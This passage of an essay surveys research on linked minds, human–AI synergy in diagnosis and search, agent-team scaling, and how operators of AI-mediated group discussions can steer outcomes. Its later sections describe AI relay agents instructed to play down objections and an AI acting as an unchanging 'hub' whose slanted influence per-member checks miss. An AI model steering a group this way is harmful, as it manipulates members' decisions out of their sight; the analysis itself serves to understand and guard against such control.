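Christine Korsgaard, another critic of Parfit, argues that individuality is a practical necessity. A person has one body, which can't go left and right at once, so they have to settle on one plan despite competing desires. Christie adds that humans are physically separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen reply that human culture already resembles a hive, and that some people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, say they have no strong sense of a lasting self. They note that both critics accept that technology could change these constraints.

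Finally, they reply that a hivemind might be a larger individual, which would preserve much of what people value in individualism. That answers Korsgaard but weakens the argument about impartiality, because if individuals' values carry over to a larger individual, their self-serving bias may too.

The second objection is that regimes that put the collective above its members, including communist ones, caused enormous suffering. Danaher and Petersen respond that communists wanted equality and an end to capitalism, not a single group mind, and that nobody should force people to join one. They add that earlier attempts at unity may have failed because the technology to overcome people's separateness didn't exist. But people's separateness also allowed them to resist those regimes, so technology that removed it could make a bad collective last longer.

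The third objection is that consent may matter only in a world of separate individuals, or that nobody may be able to validly agree to give up their individuality, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen answer that people still live in an individualist world, so its moral rules should govern the transition. They also think joining differs importantly from slavery, because a slave keeps a sense of self but loses freedom. Someone who joins partially should be free to withdraw, and someone who gives up their separate self completely is more like a person choosing euthanasia. They recommend trying moderate forms of joining before doing anything irreversible.

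### Whose desire is it?

That defence assumes that members can tell whether they still want to belong. Lyreskog and colleagues question this, because they worry that interfaces could give a person new desires of unclear origin. According to standard theories, people act together only if each of them intends to and knows that the others do too. But if software combined neural signals from thousands of people into a decision, perhaps none of them would recognise it as their own.

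Studies of split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's two halves, make the worry more credible. In the experiments Zohny and Savulescu describe, researchers show a word only to the right half, and the patient's left hand picks the matching object. The left half, which usually controls speech, hasn't seen the word, so when researchers ask about the choice, the patient may make up a reason without realising it. People can sincerely explain an action and still be wrong about where it came from. A member of a merged mind might similarly make up a reason for a desire that came from someone else.

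A large network of linked brains could concentrate control. Lyreskog and colleagues imagine a system in which a handful of a thousand members receive all the data and the rest receive only some of it. If that handful could also alter what the others received, they would have an unusually powerful means of control, because a person who receives an altered desire may have nothing to compare it with, whereas a person who reads a slanted summary can compare it with their own opinion.

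Even when only two people merge, one could dominate the other. Zohny and Savulescu call a fully merged couple a "singular duo", and warn that one mind might decide everything the pair says or does. They also describe a subtler kind of abuse, in which Sarah's partner secretly passes a weak electric current through parts of her brain whenever she starts to question the relationship, to make her feel more attached and less willing to take risks. Sarah thinks her feelings have changed naturally.

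The studies they cite for this case measured willingness to take risks, so the effect on attachment is speculative. They also point out that a digital link might make abuse easier to prove than in ordinary relationships. The law could require manufacturers to show users exactly what the interface does and warn them of unauthorised use, though a skilled partner might hack the software.

Zohny and Savulescu also helped write the earlier paper *Merging Minds*, which calls for new concepts of agency and responsibility. But in their later paper, they argue that ordinary medical ethics can handle most cases in a clinic. If Sarah and her partner have separate interests, a therapist should protect Sarah, and if they have become one mind, the therapist can treat that mind as one patient. This approach works well in clear cases but is less helpful when Sarah says she is happy and her therapist can't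 tell whether this reflects her own interests or her partner's influence.

### What could consent and exit mean?

Informed consent normally requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. A note in Danaher and Nyholm's *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021) suggests that merging might be a "transformative experience", the philosopher L. A. Paul's term for one that people can't rationally evaluate until they have had it. Trying a mild link first would help, but might reveal little about a much deeper one.

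The comparison with euthanasia is also incomplete, because a merged mind would keep the person's body and memories, which no one can use after euthanasia. The other members therefore stand to gain from getting someone to agree, which is a reason to look harder for signs of pressure.

Zohny and Savulescu suggest that a rapid merger could end a person's psychological identity, while a gradual one might preserve it. A gradual merger is therefore less like dying, but there may be no clear moment at which the person decides to go through with it.

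Zohny and Savulescu consider partial unions in which one member wants a "divorce" and the other doesn't, and they see no reason to compel anyone to go on sharing their experiences. That principle is sound, but a member could still lose a great deal by leaving. In a deep merger, recalling some memories might require both brains, so a person who left would lose them. Lyreskog and colleagues add that it's unclear who would be responsible afterwards for what the merged mind had done. If nobody were, members could commit a crime together and escape blame by disconnecting.

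People could protect themselves with an advance directive, a document that records what they want done if they later lose the ability to decide. Before merging, Sarah might ask doctors to disconnect her if her core values change, but after such a change she may no longer want to leave. Zohny and Savulescu compare this to a patient whose brain implant relieves her Parkinson's symptoms but alters her personality, contrary to her directive. She then refuses an adjustment that might restore her old self. They conclude that directives are poorly suited to such cases. Somebody would also need the power to disconnect Sarah against her present wishes, and could abuse it.

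Links might be safer if they switched off regularly and stayed off until each member, while separate, chose to reconnect. Sarah would then have time to think without her partner's stimulation, and a therapist could talk to her alone. This wouldn't undo lasting changes to her personality, and it would work only while there was still a separate Sarah to ask. A hivemind in the narrow sense has no separate members, so nobody in it could take back their consent.

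## What do people add once the machines are strong?

Suppose the doctors at a hospital diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own and 85% with advice from an AI system, while the AI alone gets 90% right. The advice helps the doctors, but the hospital would make fewer mistakes if they stopped overruling the AI.

Researchers call it human augmentation when people and AI together outperform people alone, and human–AI synergy when they also outperform the AI alone. Only synergy is evidence that the people contribute something, and researchers have found it much less often.

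### When people have the final say

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons in all. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' g).

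The result depended on which partner was stronger and on the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 above the people, but when the AI was better, it scored 0.54 below the AI. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text. But that gain was not significantly different from zero, and only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation.

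Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study by Cabrera and colleagues. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer with 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

If the people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The combination came close to this limit on birds but fell far short on reviews. A review is either fake or genuine, so when a person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. On these figures, it would be the AI about seven times in ten. To beat the AI, people would have to choose correctly between the two answers more often than that, but the combined score implies that they did so about six times in ten.

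Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain both results. It is also uncomfortable, because the AI will be the stronger partner on more tasks as models improve.

The meta-analysis has less evidence on other ways of working together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so little data the true gain could be zero.

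The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 examples in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found an average synergy of −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure clearly differed from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it.

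This makes sense, since an explanation can teach people when to trust the AI only if they later learn whether the AI was right. But only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. The studies that gave feedback may also have had easier tasks or more motivated participants.

### What doctors catch and models miss

Doctors can also gain almost nothing from using a language model that diagnoses better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly gave some of its 50 doctors access to a model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

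Other medical studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of AI in health care. They found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians and AI working together outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

The alternative is to keep the judgements separate and let software combine them. Berger and colleagues call synergy "well documented" under those conditions. For example, in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had made of 2,133 written cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

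The software first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplied the points by a weight that reflected how accurate that doctor or model had been on other cases. Suppose a model with a weight of 1.2 puts asthma first and bronchitis second, while a doctor with a weight of 1 lists only bronchitis. Asthma gets 1.2 points and bronchitis gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the collective diagnosis is bronchitis.

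The five models combined did better than 85% of the doctors, but groups that mixed doctors and models outperformed groups of only doctors or only models. The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from the AI's list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of those. Even for the model that missed the fewest, a doctor could supply the missing diagnosis in about one in ten of all cases.

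A weaker partner can therefore improve a stronger one, but the possible gain shrinks quickly as the gap in accuracy widens. Suppose a person and a machine both estimate a number without bias, and the standard deviation of the person's errors is k times the machine's. The best weighted average gives the person a positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is below 1/k. If the errors are uncorrelated, this average has an expected squared error lower than the machine's alone by a fraction 1/(1 + k²).

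| Person's typical error compared with the machine's | Correlation below which the person helps | Cut in squared error if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 50% |
| 2 times as large | 0.5 | 20% |
| 5 times as large | 0.2 | 4% |
| 10 times as large | 0.1 | 1% |

These gains also require weighting the two estimates correctly. If the person's errors are twice as large as the machine's, a simple average has a squared error 25% higher than the machine's estimate alone.

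Zöller and colleagues used models that are now old, and a newer study suggests doctors may now have less to add. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with intermediate and senior doctors on 40 cases, and counted a group of doctors as correct on a case if more than half of them got it right. The model was correct in 36 cases and the senior doctors in 23. The model was also correct in every case that either group of doctors got right.

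With the model's help, the senior doctors' score rose to 33 cases and the intermediate doctors' score rose from 16 to 27. Both groups improved a great deal but still scored below the model. Rare diseases probably favour a system trained on text about all of them, and counting by majority doesn't show whether any individual doctor was right when the model was wrong. Still, on these cases a hospital would have gained nothing by letting the majority of its doctors overrule the model.

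### Searching for a hidden word

People might help more with a search, where a group can benefit from someone who looks in an unlikely place. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked players to find a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess, players saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player saw the best guess from the previous round.

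In some games, a different person played each round. In others, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, played every round. In hybrid games, the software randomly chose a person or the model for each round, and people didn't know that some guesses might come from an AI.

In each round, Li and colleagues recorded the best score a game had reached so far, then averaged these scores over all ten rounds. Hybrid groups averaged 87.8, AI-only groups averaged 65.3, and human-only groups fell in between. When the model played alone, it almost always kept guessing words close to the hint, even a poor one, and only 37% of its guesses in a game were distinct words. Making its output more random did not raise its score. People were more willing to abandon a bad hint, and the model did much better when it could build on their guesses.

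Another model could replace part of what people add. Groups that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8, better than either model alone but well below groups that included people.

But the human-only groups caught up with the hybrid groups by the last two rounds. The hybrid groups had a better average score across all rounds because they got close to the word sooner. The AI was also the weaker partner here, so the result fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. A model better at abandoning bad hints might not need people.

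Groups might also behave differently if people knew about the AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were dealing with bots.

### Do more agents solve harder problems?

Even if a second model can replace part of what people add, a very large number of agents may not replace the rest. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that more agents mainly help finish many problems sooner, and add much less to the ability to solve harder ones.

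Naam compares several ways results might grow with the number of agents. Under a power law, results are proportional to the number of agents raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the results takes four times as many agents, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Under logarithmic growth, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount to the results. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams shows logarithmic growth or slower.

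Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, make much more generous assumptions. One model Naam cites, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That would correspond to an exponent of about 0.1. But the figure measures total AI use rather than team size, and it counts experiments regardless of how hard or useful they were. A shortage of chips could also have limited the number of experiments.

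Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like. He also extrapolates curves from around 100 agents to a billion.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports better evidence for his distinction, from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. When the teams had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer.

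In a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, however, teams scored higher on some benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time, and only the team finished one of the tasks. Understanding AI considers the question open because the study covers only a few examples.

The most famous result doesn't settle this question. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the problem needed so many. The company had not tried it with 1,000 because such runs are very expensive. He attributed less than 10% of the success to using many agents and most of it to the underlying model.

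The philosopher Toby Ord has applied a formula economists use for human teams to groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents. In the formula, N workers make progress N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for these agents. At 0.6, a team of 100 would work about 16 times as fast as one agent but use about six times as much total labour to finish the same job.

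Larger groups of AI agents can even do worse than smaller ones. In a game studied by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard, each agent sees part of a national flag, and the group has to agree on the country. The best group size was 16, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*. Smaller groups didn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that teams of different models did better than teams of one model, and that clear human instructions mattered more than extra agents.

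When agents do AI research, working faster can also make them more capable, because the next model may solve problems that the current one can't. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, and saw no strong diminishing returns so far. This counts against Naam's wider view that AI research can't yet sustain its own acceleration. But the estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, and it covers everything AI does for the company's research, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding more agents.

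### Telling the machine what it doesn't know

Every copy of a model has the same information, but a person may know something that isn't in any of them. For example, a nurse may have noticed that a patient stopped taking a medicine. If no one wrote this down, better reasoning by the model would not reveal it.

A group still has to use such information. Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when the facts everyone shares point to the wrong choice and only one or a few members hold the facts that point to the right one. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that Anthropic gave this kind of problem to groups of four agents. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although Claude Mythos 5 groups did so about 85% of the time. A single agent with all the evidence was almost always right.

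The last result matters most for people. The group struggled to get the decisive facts heard, and its four members did worse at this than one that had all the facts from the start. The nurse might therefore contribute most by telling a single capable model about the medicine and leaving the diagnosis to it.

This role may also shrink as agents gain access to people's records. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that one of his personal agents found a wrong project number in an email he had sent to his town about a permit. He had also expected people to be needed for some time to organise teams of agents, but now thinks he was wrong because AI has learned to organise the work itself. People may still improve the results by directing the agents, as the NTT and Harvard study found, but they can't count on managing better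 than the machines.

### Why the right to decide doesn't depend on being right

People's different errors and private information are valuable only if they improve the result. The right to decide what a group should try to achieve does not depend on whether it improves the result.

Suppose an AI reliably estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of having cancer. Whether to have a biopsy depends on how bad the patient considers each possible mistake. If missing a cancer would be m times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of cancer is above 1/(1 + m). The biopsy makes sense for a patient who sets m at 20, because the threshold is about 5%, but not for one who sets it at 5, because the threshold is about 17%. A doctor who estimates the probability less accurately than the AI would be no better placed than the AI to choose m for either patient.

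Certainty about the cancer would settle this case, but not every case. A singer might know for certain that an operation would add two years to her life and destroy her voice. She would still have to decide whether the extra years are worth losing her voice.

Correctly predicting a person's choice doesn't give anyone the right to make it for her, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't remove the need for an election. This holds even though an AI might predict her choice, perhaps better than her family could. She may change her mind when deciding, and she will live with the result. Members of a group can also refuse a plan that would benefit the majority at their expense, even if they are poor at predicting its effects.

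People often choose goals badly, and their choices can harm others. For example, someone with false beliefs about a vaccine may oppose a programme that would protect their neighbours. This is a good reason to inform people and to protect some rights from majority votes, but it does not show that the most accurate forecaster should rule. A forecaster can predict a policy's effects accurately while holding any view of which effects are good, and so may want something different from everyone else.

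People can also take responsibility. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) argues that AI lacks values of its own and "cannot bear responsibility". Whether future systems could have values is debatable, but at present the people who decide to rely on a model, unlike the model itself, can be voted out of office or made to pay compensation.

People can keep this authority without having the final say on every case. A website's users could decide how many genuine reviews they are willing to lose to remove one fake, then let the AI judge each review without overriding it. In Cabrera's experiment, this would have avoided the drop from 73% to 69%. Users would also keep control of that trade-off, which accuracy can't settle, provided they could inspect the results and change the rule.

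They could lose that authority without anyone deciding to take it away. Yasseri and colleagues point out that a machine's outputs can gain authority through delegation and an organisation's rules. If a hospital requires doctors to explain in writing every time they disagree with the AI's recommendation, but never when they agree, busy doctors will tend to agree. They may then stop asking patients how they weigh the risks, even though the AI is no more accurate than before the rule.

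## How can whoever runs the links steer the group?

A hospital that makes doctors explain a decision only when they disagree with the AI changes what they decide without giving them orders or false information. The operator of a linked group can influence its members in many similar ways, such as by changing who hears whom or which question comes first. These changes can lead members to a different decision even if every message they receive is accurate.

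Economists and political scientists studied such effects long before people used language models in group discussions. Their theoretical models and laboratory games show how strong the effects can be, but not how often operators use them on real populations.

### Seven control points

Suppose a town uses an online platform to decide whether to close a street to through traffic. The operator can steer the group at seven points, in roughly this order.

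| Control point | What the operator decides | How it could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Who can take part | Commuters join and outnumber the residents |
| Question | What members discuss | A yes-or-no question leaves out closing the street at school times |
| Relay | Which remarks reach other members, and in what words | Residents' stories of near misses never reach the drivers |
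| Ranking | What members see first | Most people read only the top few proposals |
| Instructions to the AI | What the software looks for and stresses | The assistant mentions the cost of closure in every answer |
| Counting | How votes become a decision | A rule that favours broad approval picks a different winner from a simple majority |
| Memory | What the next discussion starts from | The record lists a proposal as rejected and omits the reasons |

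An operator can't avoid most of these choices. For example, someone has to choose between a simple majority and bridging. Both rules are defensible, but anyone who can estimate the votes beforehand can choose the one that gives the result they want.

The order in which options are presented can matter as much as how choices are counted. The AI agents in Microsoft's simulated market strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so an operator could probably have redirected much of the trade by delaying some offers for a few seconds.

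One sentence in the AI's instructions can affect the relay, the ranking and the summary in every room at once. An operator could tell the relaying agents in a conversational swarm to play down an objection just by changing their instructions. With 50 human moderators, the operator would have to brief each one, and any of them might refuse or tell the members.

### What happens when everyone listens to one hub

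The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how opinions spread. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) introduces it with the adage that you are the average of the five people you spend the most time with. Everyone starts with an opinion in the form of a number, such as the cost of a project. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, which may include their own:

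new opinion of i = sum over all j of (T_ij × old opinion of j)

T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least through intermediaries, the group normally ends up agreeing on one number. (An exception is a pair of people who each adopt the other's opinion completely, and so swap opinions forever.)

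The final number is a weighted average of everyone's first opinions. A person's weight in it, s, is their influence, and it follows a similar rule:

s_j = sum over all i of (s_i × T_ij)

People are therefore influential if influential people listen to them. Golub and Jackson (2010) point out in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, uses a related calculation.

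Now suppose one member is a hub. Everyone else gives the hub's opinion weight w. The hub gives its own opinion weight h and spreads the remaining 1 − h equally over the others. If the hub's influence is s, the others share the remaining 1 − s, so:

s = h × s + w × (1 − s)

s = w / (w + 1 − h)

With w = 0.2 and h = 0.8, the hub's influence is 0.2/0.4, or one half. The formula doesn't include the number of members, so in a group of 1,001, the hub still supplies half of the final opinion and each of the others supplies 0.05%.

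Suppose the truth is 100, the ordinary members' first opinions average 100, and the hub starts at 120.

| Round | Hub, if h = 0.8 | Others' average, if h = 0.8 | Others' average, if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 116 | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 113.6 | 106.4 | 107.2 |
| 3 | 112.2 | 107.8 | 109.8 |
| 10 | 110.1 | 109.9 | 117.9 |
| Eventually | 110 | 110 | 120 |

In the last column, the hub gives no weight to the others, so it stays at 120. The others gradually move to 120 as long as they give the hub any weight, however small. A language model that gives everyone the same answer and doesn't change it during the discussion is a hub of this kind.

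Members don't reduce the hub's influence by talking to one another if they keep giving the hub the same weight. If they give it 20% of their attention, a hub with h = 0.8 has half the influence however they divide the other 80% among themselves. A hub can also have this much influence while getting very little attention. With w = 0.01 and h = 0.99, it still has half, because it gives the members as little attention as they give it.

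### When does a large society become accurate?

Golub and Jackson asked when people who average opinions in this way will find the truth. They assumed that initial opinions are independent, average out to the truth, and always contain some error. They proved that as a society grows, its final opinion approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

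The reason is the same as for pooled guesses. If everyone's first opinion has an error with variance v, the variance of the final error is v times the sum of the squared influences. A hub with half the influence contributes v/4, and adding members can't remove it. With this hub, a society of 1,001 people, or even a million, is only as accurate as the simple average of four independent people.

A final squared error of v/4 is much lower than a typical member's v, but far higher than the error from a simple average of the same people's first opinions. An operator who was the hub could truthfully advertise that the group does better than its average member, while supplying half of every decision. It could raise the final figure by 10 just by raising its own first figure by 20.

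However, a group's accuracy doesn't show that control is widely spread. Golub and Jackson acknowledge that a society can benefit from listening to a few pundits if their information is much better than everyone else's. Whoever controlled a hub with excellent information and all the influence would give the group accurate answers only for as long as they chose to.

The theorem's condition doesn't rule out steering either. Suppose a discussion has 1,000 rooms, and an AI agent in each supplies a fifth of what its room contributes to the final opinion. Each agent has 0.02% of the total influence, and that share would shrink if the operator added rooms. But together the agents supply a fifth of the final opinion, and if they all follow the same slanted instruction, their errors don't cancel. The theorem assumes independent errors, so checking each member's influence separately wouldn't reveal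 the steering.

Influence can also be hard to see. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, people stand in a line, and each gives 90% of their weight to the person ahead and 10% to the person behind. The first person, who has no one ahead, gives the 90% to themselves. In a long line, the first person has about 89% of the influence, but only one other person listens to them directly, so counting followers would not identify them as the leader.

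Quick agreement isn't a good sign either. If everyone adopts one person's opinion, they agree after one round but are only as accurate as that person.

### Where the model is unrealistic

People stop giving weight to a source that turns out to be wrong, and Golub and Jackson call their own model "rigid" for ignoring this. They suggest that a society could learn well if most people came to ignore stubborn or insular groups. But that requires people to recognise such a group, which is difficult if its opinions reach them through others or if the truth only becomes known years later.

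The model also assumes that everyone speaks at once and starts with an opinion. In real conversations, people often speak in turn, and *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that early speakers then have too much influence over the group's beliefs. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) finds that when many people start with no opinion, the group may use only a fraction of its members' information, even in networks that would be accurate in DeGroot's model. In both cases, an operator who decides who speaks first would have more power than the model implies.

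*Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) shows that an accurate society can become inaccurate if people give more weight to the opinions of members with many connections. A platform may encourage this by displaying follower counts.

Other researchers have looked for rules that would protect a group against members who don't average honestly. In *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021), people keep their opinion if it is close to the average of their neighbours', and otherwise move only as far as needed to get close to it. This resembles how people often behave, since few change a cost estimate because a colleague's is slightly different.

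The model is simple, but it predicts the right direction in at least one experiment. In Becker and colleagues' network study, groups with one highly connected member moved towards that member's guess. But many collective decisions are about what people want, so they have no true value to approach. The formula could still describe how much the hub influences people in these decisions, but the theorem about accuracy would not apply.

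### How the order of votes picks the winner

An operator can steer a group without contributing an opinion to the discussion. Suppose three residents are deciding how to spend a grant.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Library | Buses |
| Ben | Library | Buses | Park |
| Carla | Buses | Park | Library |

Different majorities prefer the park to the library, the library to the buses, and the buses to the park, so every option loses to one of the others. If the residents vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants the buses can therefore hold the vote between the park and the library first. The park wins that vote and then loses to the buses, even though the chair counts every vote correctly.

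Ana, who likes buses least, could prevent this if she knew the order in advance. She could vote for the library in the first round, and the library would then beat the buses in the second. But a chair who expected the residents to think ahead could put the library against the buses first and leave the park for the second round. Ben would see that the library would lose to the park, which he likes least, so he would vote for the buses, and they would win both rounds.

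The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that controlling the agenda can give someone much more power when there are many options. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), he treated options as points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as a tax rate and a number of bus routes, and assumed that each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal. Unless one option can't lose to any other, which almost never happens, someone who controls the agenda can lead the voters from any option to any other through a series of majority votes. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. The voters can even end up with an option they all like less than another.

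Suppose, for example, that a fund pays three residents, Ana, Ben and Carla, £30 each, and its manager keeps the rest. The manager proposes three changes, one at a time, and each resident votes for any change that pays them more.

| Vote | Ana | Ben | Carla | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £30 | £30 | £30 | |
| 1 | £40 | £40 | £0 | Ana and Ben |
| 2 | £0 | £41 | £1 | Ben and Carla |
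| 3 | £1 | £0 | £2 | Ana and Carla |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, but after three votes the residents have £3 between them and the manager has £87.

Real voters would probably stop the manager before the third vote. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains that McKelvey's result requires an agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences and can hold any number of votes. Members also have to vote for whichever option they prefer at each step, even if it is only slightly better for them.

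Much of the danger goes away if the final vote includes the existing arrangement, as it normally does in British and American parliamentary procedure. A proposal then can't win unless a majority prefers it to what they already have. With this rule, the residents would have voted three to none to keep their original £30 each rather than accept the manager's last offer. The chair could still choose among the proposals that beat the existing arrangement, and there may be many.

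Feld and colleagues also show that agenda control gets harder when voters' ideals are arranged fairly evenly around a centre. Their argument uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideals on either side. Their geometry implies that a winning proposal can be at most two radii further from the centre than the option it replaces. If the yolk has a radius of 1, moving the group from the centre to an option 20 units away takes at least ten votes, and the proposals may have to jump wildly from side to side, so members are likely to notice.

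An AI system might satisfy McKelvey's conditions better than a human chair. The Habermas Machine already predicts how each person will rank a statement, and software can write a new proposal after each result. Members then can't plan ahead, because nobody has written the next proposal yet. Software would still need accurate predictions and members willing to sit through many votes, and the Habermas Machine holds only a short sequence of votes, not an unlimited agenda.

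### Do real committees fall for it?

The Caltech economist Charles Plott and his colleague Michael Levine came to study agenda influence through their flying club, which was about to hold one meeting to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier discussions had left a few hundred possible fleets, and members disagreed strongly about them. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda, as they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

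They then studied agendas in experiments and concluded that, in some circumstances, someone who controlled only the agenda could seemingly control a group's decision. They did not claim to know how wide that range of circumstances was. The result was also open to doubt because the experiments had severely restricted conversation among committee members, who might have resisted if they could have talked freely.

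Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, tested this in a setting designed to encourage discussion. The agenda remained a predominant factor in what the groups chose, although several theories predicted it would matter less. Discussion therefore doesn't reliably protect a committee from whoever sets the agenda. To defeat the chair, Ana needs to know the order of votes and understand where it leads, not just explain why she likes parks.

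Members may also be reluctant to punish a chair who exploits the position. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had laboratory committees vote on a series of proposals that everyone knew in advance. Members traded votes, and these deals favoured the early proposals. Some committees had a chair who controlled the order and arranged it to suit themselves. Members punished chairs for this only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did and so apparently remained popular partners.

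Making the order irrelevant may not solve the problem. *No Way Out* (2025) studies committees that choose policies repeatedly and identifies a trade-off. When no agenda can change the path of decisions, an interest group can make its favoured policy win more often by influencing the committee in just one period. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to check who can influence members as well as who sets the agenda.

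### Can the links alone shift a vote?

The arrangement of links can favour one side even if everyone has the same number of links. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with 2,520 people recruited online. In each game, 24 players were split into two parties, usually of 12 each, and had four minutes to settle on their votes. Players earned most if their own party got more than 60% of the vote, a quarter as much if the other party did, and nothing if neither did, so they had a reason to vote with the other party if it was going to win.

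Each player saw a continuously updated poll of six others. In the basic version, every poll covered three people from each party. Each party won about a quarter of the games, and the rest ended in deadlock.

The researchers then rearranged the links, but each player still saw six others and was seen by six others. Suppose the parties are yellow and purple. Each party has 12 members, and each member appears in six polls, so each party has 72 appearances to distribute.

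| Who sees the poll | Yellow members in each poll | Purple members in each poll |
|---|---|---|
| 12 yellow players | 4 | 2 |
| 6 purple players | 4 | 2 |
| 6 other purple players | 0 | 6 |

Yellow has a majority in 18 of the 24 polls, although each party appears 72 times. Purple has wasted half of its appearances on six people who already support it. Politicians do something similar, known as gerrymandering, when they redraw voting districts to pack their opponents into a few seats.

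Stewart and colleagues measure the imbalance with an influence gap. If at least half of the people in a player's poll belong to the player's party, the poll's score is the fraction who do. Otherwise, the score is minus the fraction who belong to the other party. A party's influence gap is its members' average score minus the other party's average. In this example, yellow's average is 0.67 and purple's is 0.17, so yellow has a gap of 0.5. Stewart and colleagues also used a gap of 0.5 in their main test.

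The favoured party won significantly more often than its opponent, with 57% of the vote on average and as much as 67% in one game. The average is less than two votes above an even split, but the party gained this advantage even though the players saw only truthful polls and knew that each poll covered just part of the group.

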